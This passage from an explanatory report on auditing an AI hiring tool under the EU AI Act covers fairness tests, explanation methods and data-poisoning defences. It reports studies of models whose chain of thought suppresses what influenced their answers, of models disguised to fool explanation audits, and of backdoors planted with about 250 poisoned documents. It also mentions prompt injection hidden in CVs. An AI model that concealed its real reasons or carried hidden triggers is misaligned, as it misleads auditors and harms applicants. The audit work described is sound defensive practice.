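Using several methods together offers some protection, since models disguised against LIME did not fool SHAP. In *SHLIME*, Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues (2025) repeated the COMPAS experiment and then tested combinations of LIME and SHAP on models of varying accuracy. Some combinations detected hidden bias substantially better than either method alone. A provider that knew which combination an auditor would use might still design a model to evade it, so auditors have a reason to vary their methods.

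*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) proposes attaching a short card to each explanation so that professionals and laypeople can see the explanation's limitations. For the ranking tool, a card could state the background group behind the Shapley values and warn that the credit for A is not what an applicant would lose without it. The paper links these cards to Articles 13 and 86.

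### Language models that state their reasons

If the ranking tool runs on a language model, it can write its reasons in plain English. Many models also produce a chain of thought, a step-by-step text that comes before the answer. Researchers call this text faithful if it names the factors that influenced the answer. Fluent text can be unfaithful, for example if a model favours a familiar name but gives teamwork as the reason.

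In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) measured faithfulness in 12 open-weight reasoning models. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions once without a hint and once with each of six types of hint, for a total of 41,832 runs. One type of hint used the models' tendency to agree with the user. The hint influenced the answer in 10,276 cases, and Young checked whether the chain of thought acknowledged the hint's influence.

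The rate at which models acknowledged hints ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Training methods and model family predicted this rate better than model size did. An earlier study by Chen and colleagues, whose design Young followed, had found rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Acknowledgement also varied by type of hint, and was only 35.5% for hints that appealed to consistency.

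A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning texts but in only about 28.6% of their final answers. Young suggests that models recognise the influence and then suppress it, though a short answer may just omit most of the reasoning. Either way, an auditor who reads only the summary that recruiters see could miss the real reason, so the provider should log the full reasoning text where it has access to it.

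The exact percentages depend on how the cases are classified. When Young classified the same 10,276 cases in three ways, the rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. Exam questions with planted hints are also very different from CVs, and newer models have appeared since. An auditor should therefore test the model inside the ranking tool rather than rely on a published rate for a similar model.

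Other methods test whether the reasoning text affects the answer at all. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) tests 16 leading models, including closed ones such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus, for whether their reasoning steps are necessary and sufficient for the answer. The test needs only ordinary access to a model's outputs, so an outside auditor could use it. The paper also cites research in which errors planted after the first 70% to 85% of a reasoning chain no longer affected the answer. A recruiter who carefully reads the final steps might therefore be reading text that did not affect the answer.

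*Position* (2026), a paper on training language models to be consistent with themselves, describes a method that suits the ranking tool especially well. Testers take the factor the reasoning text presents as decisive, change it in the input and check whether the model behaves as its reasoning implies. If the tool attributes a low score to a missing till certificate, the auditor adds the certificate and checks whether the score rises. The auditor should also change something the text never mentions, such as the applicant's name. If the score changes, the stated reasons were incomplete.

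### Should auditors test behaviour instead?

These checks all compare an explanation with what the model does, but an auditor could instead test behaviour alone. The models that Slack and colleagues disguised still discriminated against real people, and comparing outcomes by race or gender would have revealed this, whatever LIME and SHAP showed. This comparison measures the harm directly and needs no access to the model's internals. Slack and colleagues also cite the computer scientist Zachary Lipton, who argued in 2018 that explanations produced after the fact can never definitively prove or disprove that a model is unfair.

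Behavioural tests can miss problems that nobody thought to measure. Suppose a tool that ranks job applicants marks down career breaks. An auditor who compares only men and women with unbroken careers will miss this. Feature attributions for a few hundred applications might show that breaks carry unexpected weight, and the auditor could then test CVs that are identical except for a break. Even imperfect attributions are useful here, because the auditor needs them only to decide what to test next.

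The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that high-stakes decisions should rely on models that people can read directly. If a CV-screening tool awarded points for ten listed qualifications, the points table would be the explanation, so nobody would need to test whether the explanation matched how the tool worked. The tool could still discriminate, because one of the qualifications may be more common among men. A points table also captures less of a free-text CV than a language model can.

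To judge whether a system is accurate or discriminates, the auditor should rely on how it behaves and treat its explanations as leads to investigate. But good average results don't help a job applicant whose employment dates the tool misread. She needs to know how the tool interpreted her CV, and the legal rights to an explanation exist for people in her position.

Even an accurate attribution may not be enough for the person affected by a decision. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) takes up Edwards and Veale's 2017 point that an explanation is not meaningful if the person cannot use it to contest, correct or object. The European consumer organisation BEUC's *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) likewise calls for explanations under Article 86 that enable people to challenge decisions effectively. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence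 In Law* (2026), which uses credit scoring as its example, concludes that methods for generating explanations are inadequate for this purpose and that "explanation" needs a broad interpretation.

An auditor can test whether a hiring tool is explainable by having volunteers pose as applicants. In half of the cases, the auditor makes the tool misread a fact, such as by counting eight years of shop work as one. The volunteers then ask the employer for an explanation and try to tell whether the tool made a mistake. Few of them would be helped by a reply such as "experience: −0.12", but most would spot the mistake at once if told "the tool counted one year of shop experience".

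## How can an auditor test for bias, and how much is too much?

A rejected applicant who receives a good explanation can spot a mistake about her own CV, but she cannot tell whether the hiring tool ranks women lower in general. An auditor has to compare groups to find that out. Bias here means a systematic difference in how a system treats groups of people, or in how well it works for them. Auditors can measure bias in several ways, and a tool can pass one test and fail another on the same data.

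### Three measures

In the formulas below, *D* = 1 means the tool shortlists an applicant, *Y* = 1 means the applicant is suitable for the job, and *S* is the applicant's score. The subscripts *w* and *m* stand for women and men.

The selection-rate ratio compares how often each group reaches the shortlist:

$$R=\frac{P_w(D=1)}{P_m(D=1)}$$

A ratio of 1 means that women and men have the same chance of being shortlisted. The auditor needs only the numbers of applicants and shortlisted people in each group, but the ratio does not account for whether any of the applicants are suitable.

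Equal error rates take suitability into account. A false negative is a suitable applicant whom the tool leaves out, and a false positive is an unsuitable one whom it shortlists. Both should be equally common in each group:

$$P_w(D=0\mid Y=1)=P_m(D=0\mid Y=1)$$
$$P_w(D=1\mid Y=0)=P_m(D=1\mid Y=0)$$

Calibration concerns the meaning of a score. For every score *s*,

$$P_w(Y=1\mid S=s)=P_m(Y=1\mid S=s)$$

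If 70% of the men who score 0.7 are suitable, 70% of the women who score 0.7 should be suitable too. Otherwise recruiters would have a reason to read the same score differently for men and women. A related measure, predictive parity, requires that the same share of shortlisted men and shortlisted women be suitable.

### Why a tool cannot pass every test

Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for warehouse posts. 50 of the men and 30 of the women are suitable, because fewer of the women who applied have warehouse experience. These shares, 50% and 30%, are the base rates. The table shows three invented versions of the ranking tool, which differ only in how they treat the women.

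| Applicants | Shortlisted | Suitable among those shortlisted | Suitable people missed | Unsuitable people shortlisted | Selection-rate ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men, all versions | 50 | 40 (80%) | 10 of 50 (20%) | 10 of 50 (20%) | – |
| Women, predictive parity | 30 | 24 (80%) | 6 of 30 (20%) | 6 of 70 (9%) | 0.60 |
| Women, equal error rates | 38 | 24 (63%) | 6 of 30 (20%) | 14 of 70 (20%) | 0.76 |
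| Women, equal selection rates | 50 | 27 (54%) | 3 of 30 (10%) | 23 of 70 (33%) | 1.00 |

Each version is fair by the measure in its name and unfair by at least one other. The conflict does not come from a poor choice of numbers. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, derived an equation that links the false positive rate (FPR), the false negative rate (FNR), the base rate *p* and the share of selected people who are suitable (PPV):

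$$FPR=\frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{1-PPV}{PPV}\cdot(1-FNR)$$

If PPV and FNR are the same for both groups but *p* differs, the false positive rates must also differ. For the women in the predictive parity row, the equation gives a false positive rate of 0.3/0.7 × 0.2/0.8 × 0.8, or about 9%.

*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a similar result for scores. It requires that scores be calibrated, that suitable people have the same average score in each group, and that unsuitable people do too. A scoring system can meet all three conditions only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have the same base rate. The proof also covers human decision-makers, so replacing the tool with recruiters would not remove the conflict.

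Both papers responded to a dispute over COMPAS, the American score for the risk of reoffending whose data Slack and colleagues later used. Journalists at ProPublica found that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have been rated high-risk. The company behind COMPAS replied that a high-risk rating meant the same likelihood of reoffending for both groups. Chouldechova showed that both findings could be true because 51% of the black defendants in the data had reoffended, compared with 39% of the white defendants.

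This matters more in practice when the base rates are further apart. If 45 of the 100 women were suitable instead of 30, a tool with predictive parity and equal false negative rates would shortlist 16% of unsuitable women and 20% of unsuitable men. Many auditors could accept that gap. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) cites tests on 18 real-world datasets in which researchers who tolerated small gaps found many models that came close to satisfying several conflicting measures. However, Kleinberg and colleagues proved that a system can come close to meeting all their conditions only if base rates are nearly equal or its predictions are nearly perfect.

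An auditor therefore has to choose a main measure, and should base that choice on the harm errors could cause. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* suggests equal false negative rates for a screening test that triggers a second look, and equal false positive rates for decisions to detain people. The ranking tool is closer to a screening test, since recruiters look again at whoever it puts forward. The worst outcome is that a suitable person never gets that second look, so the false negative rate, the share of suitable people the tool misses, is a sensible main measure.

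It is also the hardest to obtain. The retail chain learns how well people work only if it hires them, so it has little record of which rejected applicants were suitable. An auditor can have experienced recruiters grade a random sample of applications, including rejected ones, with names and scores hidden. The graders may also be prejudiced, which is a reason to report the selection-rate ratio alongside the error rates.

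### A worked test

Suppose that over a year 1,000 men and 200 women apply to the chain. The tool shortlists 300 of the men and 42 of the women. The selection rates are 0.30 and 0.21, so the ratio is 0.70 and the difference is 0.09. The standard error, which measures how much the difference would vary by chance between samples of this size, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.30\times0.70}{1000}+\frac{0.21\times0.79}{200}}\approx0.032$$

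The 95% interval is the difference plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, which is about 0.03 to 0.15. The interval excludes zero, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference.

If only 20 women apply and the tool shortlists four, the ratio looks worse, at 0.67, but the interval for the difference now runs from about −0.08 to 0.28. The data are therefore compatible with a large disadvantage for women, no disadvantage or a small advantage. One more woman on the shortlist would raise the ratio to 0.83.

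Under a framework that sets only a threshold, the tool would fail in both cases, although the evidence is far stronger in one. The framework should also set a minimum sample size. If the true gap is nine percentage points, a test with 1,000 men and 200 women will detect it about four times in five, but a test with 20 women only about one time in six. "No significant difference" in a small sample is therefore weak evidence of fairness, and a provider should not be able to pass by testing few people. When the sample is too small, the report should record the result as inconclusive and the auditor should collect more data.

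The interval does not show why the rates differ. Suppose the tool shortlists 40% of applicants for part-time posts and 10% for manager posts, whatever their sex. If two-thirds of the men but only 37% of the women apply for part-time posts, the overall rates will still be 0.30 for men and 0.21 for women. The auditor should therefore repeat the comparison for each type of job. The simple interval also assumes that each applicant's result is independent of the others. This is only roughly true of a ranking, because shortlisting one applicant leaves one fewer place for the rest.

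*The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) cites work showing that an auditor who checks a few subgroups can miss unfairness in others. A tool might treat women and older people reasonably well on average but rank older women far too low. But each further division leaves fewer people to compare, and an auditor who makes 20 comparisons at the 95% confidence level should expect about one false alarm. The audit plan should name the subgroups in advance, or the provider and the auditor will argue afterwards about which results count.

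### The four-fifths rule and EU law

The best-known threshold comes from American employment law. In 1978 four federal agencies adopted guidelines on tests and other ways of selecting staff. Under these guidelines, published by the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, EEOC (2024), a group's selection rate is generally evidence of "adverse impact" if it is below four-fifths (0.80) of the highest group's rate. The ranking tool's ratio of 0.70 is below this threshold.

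The four-fifths ratio is only a starting point for an investigation. A gap smaller than the rule's threshold can still count as adverse impact if it is statistically and practically significant, or if the employer discouraged some groups from applying. A larger gap may not count if the numbers are small and the difference is not statistically significant. In that case, the agencies may look at results over a longer period or from similar use elsewhere. An employer can also defend a procedure that has adverse impact by showing that it validly predicts job performance.

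Quoting only the number 0.8 leaves out these qualifications. *An Analysis of the EEOCC “Four-Fifths” Rule*, an early statistical study, found that the rule can often lead to large errors, both flagging fair procedures and clearing unfair ones. If the ranking tool shortlisted 30% of men and was just as likely to shortlist women, it would still shortlist four or fewer of 20 women about 24% of the time by chance, and so fail the test. In the larger sample, the 95% interval for the ratio of 0.70 runs from about 0.53 to 0.93, so the auditor can be fairly confident that women do worse but not that the true ratio is below 0.8.

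The rule is also losing official support in the United States. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a Justice Department opinion, concluded that the guidelines are unconstitutional, mainly because employers who face liability for unequal results alone will make race-based decisions to avoid it. The opinion still accepts statistics as evidence of intentional discrimination. National Law Review's *The EEOC’s Regulatory Agenda* (2026) reported that the EEOC planned to withdraw the guidelines in November 2026, effective January 2027. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the proposal went to the White House for review. The ban on unjustified disparate impact remains in the statute, and private plaintiffs can still rely on it.

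EU discrimination law has no equivalent number. The equality directives prohibit indirect discrimination, which occurs when an apparently neutral criterion puts people of a particular sex, ethnic origin, age or other protected group at a particular disadvantage. Such a criterion is lawful only if it serves a legitimate aim and is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve it. A large gap can therefore be lawful if it results from requiring delivery drivers to hold a driving licence, and a smaller one can be unlawful if the requirement has nothing to do with the work. For direct discrimination, the ratio may not matter. A tool that deducts points for being a woman treats women less favourably even if their experience gets them shortlisted as often as men.

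A European audit can still treat a ratio below 0.8, or any statistically significant difference, as an alarm. The provider should then have to explain which criteria cause the gap, show that they matter for the job and compare the tool with less harmful alternatives. The American guidelines have a useful rule for this comparison. If two procedures are about equally valid, the employer should use the one with less adverse impact. The ranking tool would then be too biased if the provider could not justify a gap, or could reduce it without making the tool noticeably worse at finding suitable people.

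### Preventing bias and proving it

Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), an overview from Luxembourg's official standards portal, lists ISO/IEC TS 12791, a technical specification published in 2024. It covers treating unwanted bias in classification (sorting cases into categories) and regression (predicting a number), so it applies to a tool that predicts a suitability score but not to one that writes free text. Like the specification on explainability, it gives no presumption of conformity, and the European standard on bias is still a draft.

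Bias can enter at any point in a system's life. The table lists typical causes of bias in the ranking tool and the evidence an auditor should request.

| Stage | How bias can enter | What the provider can do | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data collection | Most CVs in the training data come from men | Add CVs from groups with too few, and compare the data with current applicants | Numbers by group, source and year |
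| Labels | "Suitable" means "a manager hired this person" | Use job performance, or have several people grade CVs without names | The written definition, and how often graders agreed |
| Training | The model treats career breaks as a sign of low suitability | Test the effect of such features and train alternative versions | Results by group for every version, and the reasons for the final choice |
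| Decision threshold | Many women score just below the cut-off | Compare several cut-offs | Selection and error rates at each one |
| Monitoring | Applicants change, or the tool's own shortlists become new training data | Repeat the tests at fixed intervals and after every update | Dated results, alarm levels and what staff did about alarms |

Deleting applicants' sex from the data is a popular remedy for bias, but a model can still infer it from career breaks, hobbies and job titles. Removing every trace of sex can go too far. *The Pokémon Theorem* proves that if the proportion of suitable people differs between groups, removing all group information, both overall and among equally suitable people, also removes everything that predicts suitability.

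Resampling, or changing the mix of training examples, can mislead in another way. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) cites a 2026 study by Sariola and colleagues, who resampled hiring data to give the groups equal base rates. The result looked fair by the usual measures. However, a disparity of about 10% still appeared in data from audit studies, in which researchers typically send employers matched applications that differ in a trait such as the name. If past managers rejected suitable women, the usual measures count those women as unsuitable, so a tool that also rejects them looks accurate.

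Adjusting the cut-off is technically the simplest remedy, but it should be the last one considered. Setting a separate cut-off for each group can equalise error rates. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) describes research that partly reconciles the competing measures by requiring the scores to be calibrated and only the decisions based on them to have equal error rates. But a lower cut-off for women means a man can lose a place to a woman with a lower score because of his sex. That may itself be unlawful, so the provider should first look for a cause in the data or labels, and take legal advice.

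Where a provider prefers predictive parity, the auditor should check the quality of the scores. *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (2026) describes how to turn scores into decisions that preserve predictive parity. If the scores are wrong by at most three percentage points in either group, the share of suitable people on the shortlist will differ by at most six points between groups.

### What Article 10 requires

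Article 10(2)(f) of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to examine their training, validation and testing data for biases that are likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to discrimination prohibited by EU law. Providers must pay particular attention to cases where a system's outputs influence its future inputs, as when a hiring tool's shortlists determine whom a company hires and those hires become next year's training data. Article 10(2)(g) requires appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate the biases they identify.

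For a system that involves no training, such as a fixed points table for CVs, these duties apply only to the testing data. Article 10 does not name a fairness measure, a maximum gap or a sample size. An auditor can check whether the ranking tool's provider looked for bias and acted on what it found, but the provider decides how much bias is acceptable, within the limits of discrimination law.

### Using sensitive data to find bias

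To compare ethnic groups, an auditor has to know each person's ethnic origin. Data protection law prohibits processing "special categories" of personal data, which include ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation, unless an exception applies. Sex and age are not on the list, so the comparison of men and women above needs only an ordinary legal basis. A test for bias by ethnic origin or disability also needs one of the exceptions.

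The original AI Act gave such an exception only to providers of high-risk systems, in Article 10(5). In 2026 the European Union replaced it with Article 4a, which also covers deployers of high-risk systems and the providers and deployers of all other AI systems and models. Anyone who relies on it must meet six conditions in addition to ordinary data protection law:

1. Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective.
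2. Technical limits restrict re-use, and the company applies state-of-the-art security and privacy measures, including pseudonymisation (replacing names with codes).
3. Only authorised people bound by confidentiality have access, under strict and documented controls.
4. No other party receives the data or gains access to it.
5. The company deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
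6. Its processing records explain why it strictly needed the sensitive data and why other data would not have been enough.

The exception in Article 4a(1) helps the ranking tool's provider meet its duty under Article 10 to look for bias, which begins once the high-risk rules apply. Providers can use the exception before then to prepare. The retail chain and everyone else fall under Article 4a(2), which lets them process sensitive data if this is strictly necessary to deal with biases of the kinds listed in Article 10(2)(f). That paragraph expressly creates no obligation to test, so a chain that never checks its shortlists by ethnic origin does not breach Article 4a.

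The fourth condition could make independent audits difficult. If the chain asks applicants about their ethnic origin, it apparently cannot pass the answers to the provider, and an outside auditor may also count as another party. The auditor could instead write the test, watch the chain run it and take away only the totals. The fifth condition may make it impossible to repeat the test later, so the chain should keep the totals, the method and the date after it deletes the personal data.

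The data-protection objection to Article 4a is that it encourages companies to collect the information someone would need to discriminate. Hackers could steal it, a manager could misuse it, and applicants may not feel free to refuse when a prospective employer asks for it. The company also makes the initial judgement that the data are strictly necessary, and extending the exception from high-risk systems to all AI lets more companies make that judgement.

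The legislators reply, in the preamble to the 2026 amendments, that detecting and correcting bias protects people from discrimination and is therefore a substantial public interest. They add that deployers can also cause bias, as can systems outside the high-risk class, such as tools that score applications for public permits. The reply is convincing on the main point, since nobody can calculate a group's selection rate without knowing who is in the group, but it does not justify collecting ethnic data from every applicant by default. The chain could first test the system with invented CVs, which involve no real person's data, and collect voluntary answers on a separate form only if those tests leave an important question open.

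### Language models and paired tests

Invented CVs are particularly useful if the ranking tool runs on a language model. The auditor prepares pairs of CVs that differ only in the name, for example 500 pairs with one male and one female name, and submits each CV separately alongside the same competing applications. Both CVs in a pair describe an equally suitable person, so the auditor does not need to know who would have done the job well.

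Suppose that only the version with the male name is shortlisted in 60 pairs, only the version with the female name in 40, and both get the same result in the other 400. Women are then shortlisted 20 fewer times in 500, a gap of four percentage points. The 95% interval, from about 0.1 to 7.9 points, only just excludes zero, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

A language model can also give different answers to the same CV, so the auditor should submit some CVs twice, unchanged. If identical CVs get different results in about 100 of 500 cases, most of the changes in the name test are probably random too, although the excess of 20 against women still needs an explanation. Running each CV several times reduces this noise. The auditor should use many names for each group, because a model may react to one name's associations with age or class. The auditor should also record the exact model version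 and instructions.

Asking the model whether the name mattered would not be a substitute for paired tests. Young found that reasoning models often fail to acknowledge hints that influenced their answers, and a name can also influence an answer without being acknowledged. Paired tests don't replace comparing real applicants either, because a tool may ignore names completely and still rank people low for foreign qualifications or career breaks.

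An auditor cannot calculate a selection rate from free text, so testing it takes a further step. If the tool also summarises CVs for recruiters, the auditor can give the summaries of each pair to graders who cannot see the names or pronouns, and ask whether they would invite each person to an interview. The graders might find "led a team of six" in one summary and "helped to coordinate a team" in the other.

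## How can an auditor check defences against data poisoning?

Article 15(5) of the AI Act requires providers to guard against data poisoning where appropriate. Checking whether they have done so is harder than testing for bias, because bias usually gets into training data by accident, whereas poisoning is deliberate and a competent attacker tries to leave no visible trace.

### How tampered data gets into a model

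Providers rarely create all their training data. Language models learn from text on the public web, where anyone can publish. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of the text in Wikipedia. The paper adds that companies often obtain data for later training stages from outside contractors, whom an attacker could infiltrate, although researchers have studied that route less. In the example, such contractors might have labelled old CVs "suitable" or "unsuitable" for the ranking tool's provider.

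A provider that builds on another company's model may receive one that already contains hidden behaviour. Attackers can also poison a system through user feedback. If the ranking tool retrains on new applications and recruiters' choices, part of its training data comes from job applicants, some of whom have a motive to manipulate it.

In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) describes three real attacks on systems that kept updating on what users sent. In 2016, Twitter users corrupted Microsoft's chatbot Tay in less than 24 hours. Attackers sent millions of emails to mislead Gmail's spam filter, and others submitted ransomware variants to the malware-checking service VirusTotal to make it misclassify them. NIST considers poisoning difficult in practice because the attacker needs some control over training. An auditor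 with little time should therefore start with the data that outsiders can still add to.

### Poisoned models and misleading inputs

NIST sorts attacks by when they happen and what the attacker wants. The table applies some of its categories to the ranking tool.

| Attack | Stage | Effect | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Availability poisoning | Training | The model gets worse for everyone | False labels make the shortlists useless |
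| Targeted poisoning | Training | The model fails on a few chosen inputs or one group | Applicants from one college always score low |
| Backdoor poisoning | Training, then use | The model misbehaves only when a trigger is present | Any CV containing a certain phrase reaches the top five |
| Evasion | Use | An altered input misleads an intact model | An applicant words a CV so that the tool misjudges it |
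| Prompt injection | Use | Instructions in an input redirect a language model | A CV contains text meant for the model, not the recruiter |

An auditor can usually detect a degraded model from ordinary accuracy figures, but not a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. The model performs normally on every test CV without the trigger. To use the backdoor, someone must also submit a CV that contains the trigger after the attacker has tampered with the training data.

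Poisoning that targets a whole group looks just like bias. An auditor who compares selection rates will find it only if they compare the right group. NIST cites a proof that any defence against this kind of poisoning has limits.

Attacks at the time of use leave the trained model intact. An auditor can test for them by submitting manipulated CVs, and the provider may be able to stop them by filtering incoming CVs. Poisoning changes what the model learns, and a filter helps only if someone knows what the trigger looks like.

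Definitions of data poisoning differ. The draft European standard prEN 18282, CEN-CENELEC's *Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems* (2026), also includes tampering with data that a system looks up while in use. Under this definition, altering the stored job descriptions that the ranking tool compares with each CV would count as data poisoning, even if the training data were untouched. The audit plan should state which definition it uses.

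### How many poisoned documents does it take?

Earlier research assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed share of the training data, which would make large models harder to poison because they learn from more text. In October 2025 Souly and colleagues, a team from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, tested this assumption. They trained models of four sizes from scratch, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), and gave the larger ones proportionally more text. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double the usual amount of text. They ran each set-up three times, producing 72 models.

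The harmless backdoor made a model produce gibberish after the trigger. The researchers tried 300 text excerpts with and without the trigger and measured how much more random the trigger made the output. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models had learned from more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter one.

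In an earlier experiment, the attacker controlled 0.1% of the training data. For the largest model here, that share would be 260 million tokens (words or parts of words), or about 155,000 documents of the length the team used.

The pattern also held for fine-tuning, in which a company adapts a finished model to its own purpose. The researchers fine-tuned Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests only when the trigger was present. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to how often the attack worked. Experiments with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo gave similar results. This part of the study is more relevant to a provider that fine-tunes a language model on CVs. Such a provider cannot reassure an auditor by arguing that any poisoned CVs would be a tiny fraction of its data.

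The study tested only simple backdoors, and Anthropic notes that earlier work found other behaviours, such as getting round safety rules, harder to plant than gibberish. The largest model was small compared with today's leading ones. Further training on clean data slowly weakened the backdoor that switched the output from English to German. The team did not test whether backdoors survive the safety training that commercial models go through. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) similarly concludes that the result makes poisoning more plausible but does not prove that 250 documents could teach a leading model to steal data.

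Anthropic also argues that an attacker's main obstacle is getting any chosen page into a training set, rather than the number of documents needed. An auditor can use the figure of 250 documents to plan tests, but not as a safe limit, because the number for a CV-ranking model could be higher or lower.

### Why spot checks are weak

Suppose the provider has 1,000,000 training records, including 250 poisoned ones, and the auditor reads *n* records chosen at random. The chance that the sample contains at least one poisoned record is approximately

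$$P=1-\left(1-\frac{250}{1{,}000{,}000}\right)^{n}$$

If 250 poisoned records are hidden among about 1 million, a random sample of 1,000 has only about a 22% chance of containing at least one. The auditor would have to read about 12,000 records to raise that chance to 95%. If the same 250 records were hidden among 100 million, a sample of 1,000 would have only about a 1 in 400 chance of containing one.

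The formula also assumes that the auditor recognises every poisoned record in the sample. If the auditor recognises only half of them, the 22% falls to 12%. An auditor who finds nothing suspicious in 1,000 records can be 95% confident only that less than about 0.3% of the data are poisoned. There could still be some 3,000 poisoned records, twelve times as many as in the example.

Sampling works far better if the provider knows where each record came from. Suppose all 250 poisoned records came from one contractor, who supplied 5,000 in total. A random sample of 100 records from that contractor would contain at least one poisoned record more than 99% of the time. Because the auditor does not know in advance which supplier to suspect, they can sample each one separately, checking new suppliers and sources open to the public most closely.

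### Records, hashes and suppliers

Two European documents set out what a provider should have in place. ETSI, another of the European standards organisations, has published a finished standard, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), which covers AI systems in general. The draft prEN 18282 is specific to Article 15(5) of the AI Act and may still change. The catalogue entry for its German edition, DIN's *Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems* (2026), lists 15 July 2026 as the end of the public enquiry.

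The draft groups measures against data poisoning under five headings (prevent, detect, respond, resolve and control) and has a separate clause on testing resistance to poisoning. It does not guarantee protection against all attacks. If a technique is not reasonably attainable, the provider may use another and justify the choice in the technical documentation. An auditor should read those justifications closely, because a provider could use them to avoid expensive measures.

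According to ETSI, developers are likely to discover poisoned data only after training, if at all. Those who use public data therefore have to document how they obtained it, where it came from and how the model uses it. The record should include at least the source, such as a web address, and the date and time of collection. If someone later reports that a website carried poisoned text in May, the developer can check whether it copied the site that month. To check the records, the auditor can trace 50 items from the training file back to their sources.

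A hash is a short code computed from a file, and changing a single character in the file produces a different code. ETSI requires developers to release hashes for the model components they share. The auditor can recompute the hashes of the training file and of the model the retail chain is running, then compare both with the values on record. A match shows that the file has not changed since its hash was recorded, but it could already have been poisoned by then. The provider also has to store the recorded values where the people who can edit the data cannot access them.

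ETSI requires suppliers to carry out a due diligence check on outside providers and to justify in writing the use of any poorly documented model. Companies must also rerun evaluations on released models they intend to use. The ranking tool's provider should therefore have its own test results for the language model it bought, in addition to the seller's.

An auditor can also look for two checks on labelling contractors. The provider can mix in CVs it has already graded and compare the contractor's labels with its own, and it can have two people label part of the data independently. Both checks expose careless work and widespread false labels, but they would probably miss a contractor who mislabels only the few CVs that contain a trigger.

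### Filters and searches for triggers

An outlier filter removes training records that look unlike the rest. NIST reports that such filters work better when the attacker controls a fairly large part of the data than when the attack is stealthy. In one set of experiments on malware detectors, two well-known filtering methods failed against poisoned samples with correct labels. The attacker in those experiments is in a similar position to a job applicant who can send in a CV but cannot decide how the provider labels it.

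The auditor can test a filter by adding marked, harmless records to a copy of the training data and counting how many it catches. If it catches 90%, an attacker who needs 250 poisoned records in the final data has to insert about 2,500, which gives the other controls more chances to catch them. A real attacker may disguise the records better than the auditor did, so the filter will probably catch a smaller share of them than it did in the test. Filters can also cause bias, because they may discard genuine CVs that look unusual, such as those with a long career break or a foreign degree. The auditor should check whether the filter discards genuine applications from some groups more often than others.

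Other tools search the trained model for backdoors. Some try to reconstruct the trigger, while others look for suspicious patterns inside the model. NIST notes that most backdoor defences were designed for image classifiers and fixed triggers, such as a small patch in the corner of a picture. Text allows many more possible triggers. A vocabulary of 50,000 words contains 2.5 billion ordered pairs, any of which could be a two-word trigger. A tester who scored 1,000 CVs a second would need 29 days to try every pair, and almost 4,000 years to try every three-word sequence.

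Testing with a trigger similar to the real one is also unlikely to reveal a backdoor. In the fine-tuning experiments by Souly and colleagues, backdoored models nearly always behaved normally when the input contained a similar trigger. A negative result therefore applies only to the kinds of trigger the tester searched for, and the audit report should list those kinds.

### Monitoring, retraining and rollback

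An attacker gains nothing from a backdoor until someone uses it, and monitoring may detect that use. ETSI recommends that operators analyse their logs for unexpected behaviour, including behaviour caused by poisoning. The retail chain might notice several unqualified applicants in the top five whose CVs share an odd phrase, but only if it keeps the CVs along with the scores and recruiters report absurd rankings instead of skipping them.

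Once someone has found poisoned data, the provider needs a clean version to return to. ETSI requires a tested recovery plan and recommends that operators be able to restore a known good state. The auditor can ask for a drill in which the provider restores the version from six months ago, removes one named contractor's data, retrains the model and records how long this takes. An old version is clean only if it predates the poisoning, so the provider needs records of where the data came from to choose the right one.

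Extra training on clean data is cheaper but less reliable. It only slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor in the 2025 study, and NIST describes backdoors designed to survive partial retraining. If the trigger is known, the auditor should use it to test the model again afterwards. If the backdoor came with a language model bought from a supplier, the ranking tool's provider may be unable to remove it and may have to wait for the supplier to fix it or switch to another model.

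### A guarantee from voting

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, devised a defence with a mathematical guarantee. It works in three steps.

1. A fixed rule assigns each training record to one of several separate parts. The rule uses only the content of the record itself.
2. The provider trains one model on each part.
3. The models vote on each new case, and the most common answer wins.

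Each record belongs to only one part, so adding or removing a record can change at most one vote. Let *a* be the number of votes for the winning answer and *b* the number for the runner-up. Every changed vote narrows the gap by at most two, so the result cannot change as long as the number of added or removed records is no more than

$$\left\lfloor\frac{a-b-t}{2}\right\rfloor$$

The brackets mean rounding down, and *t* is 1 if a tie would go to the runner-up and 0 if it would not.

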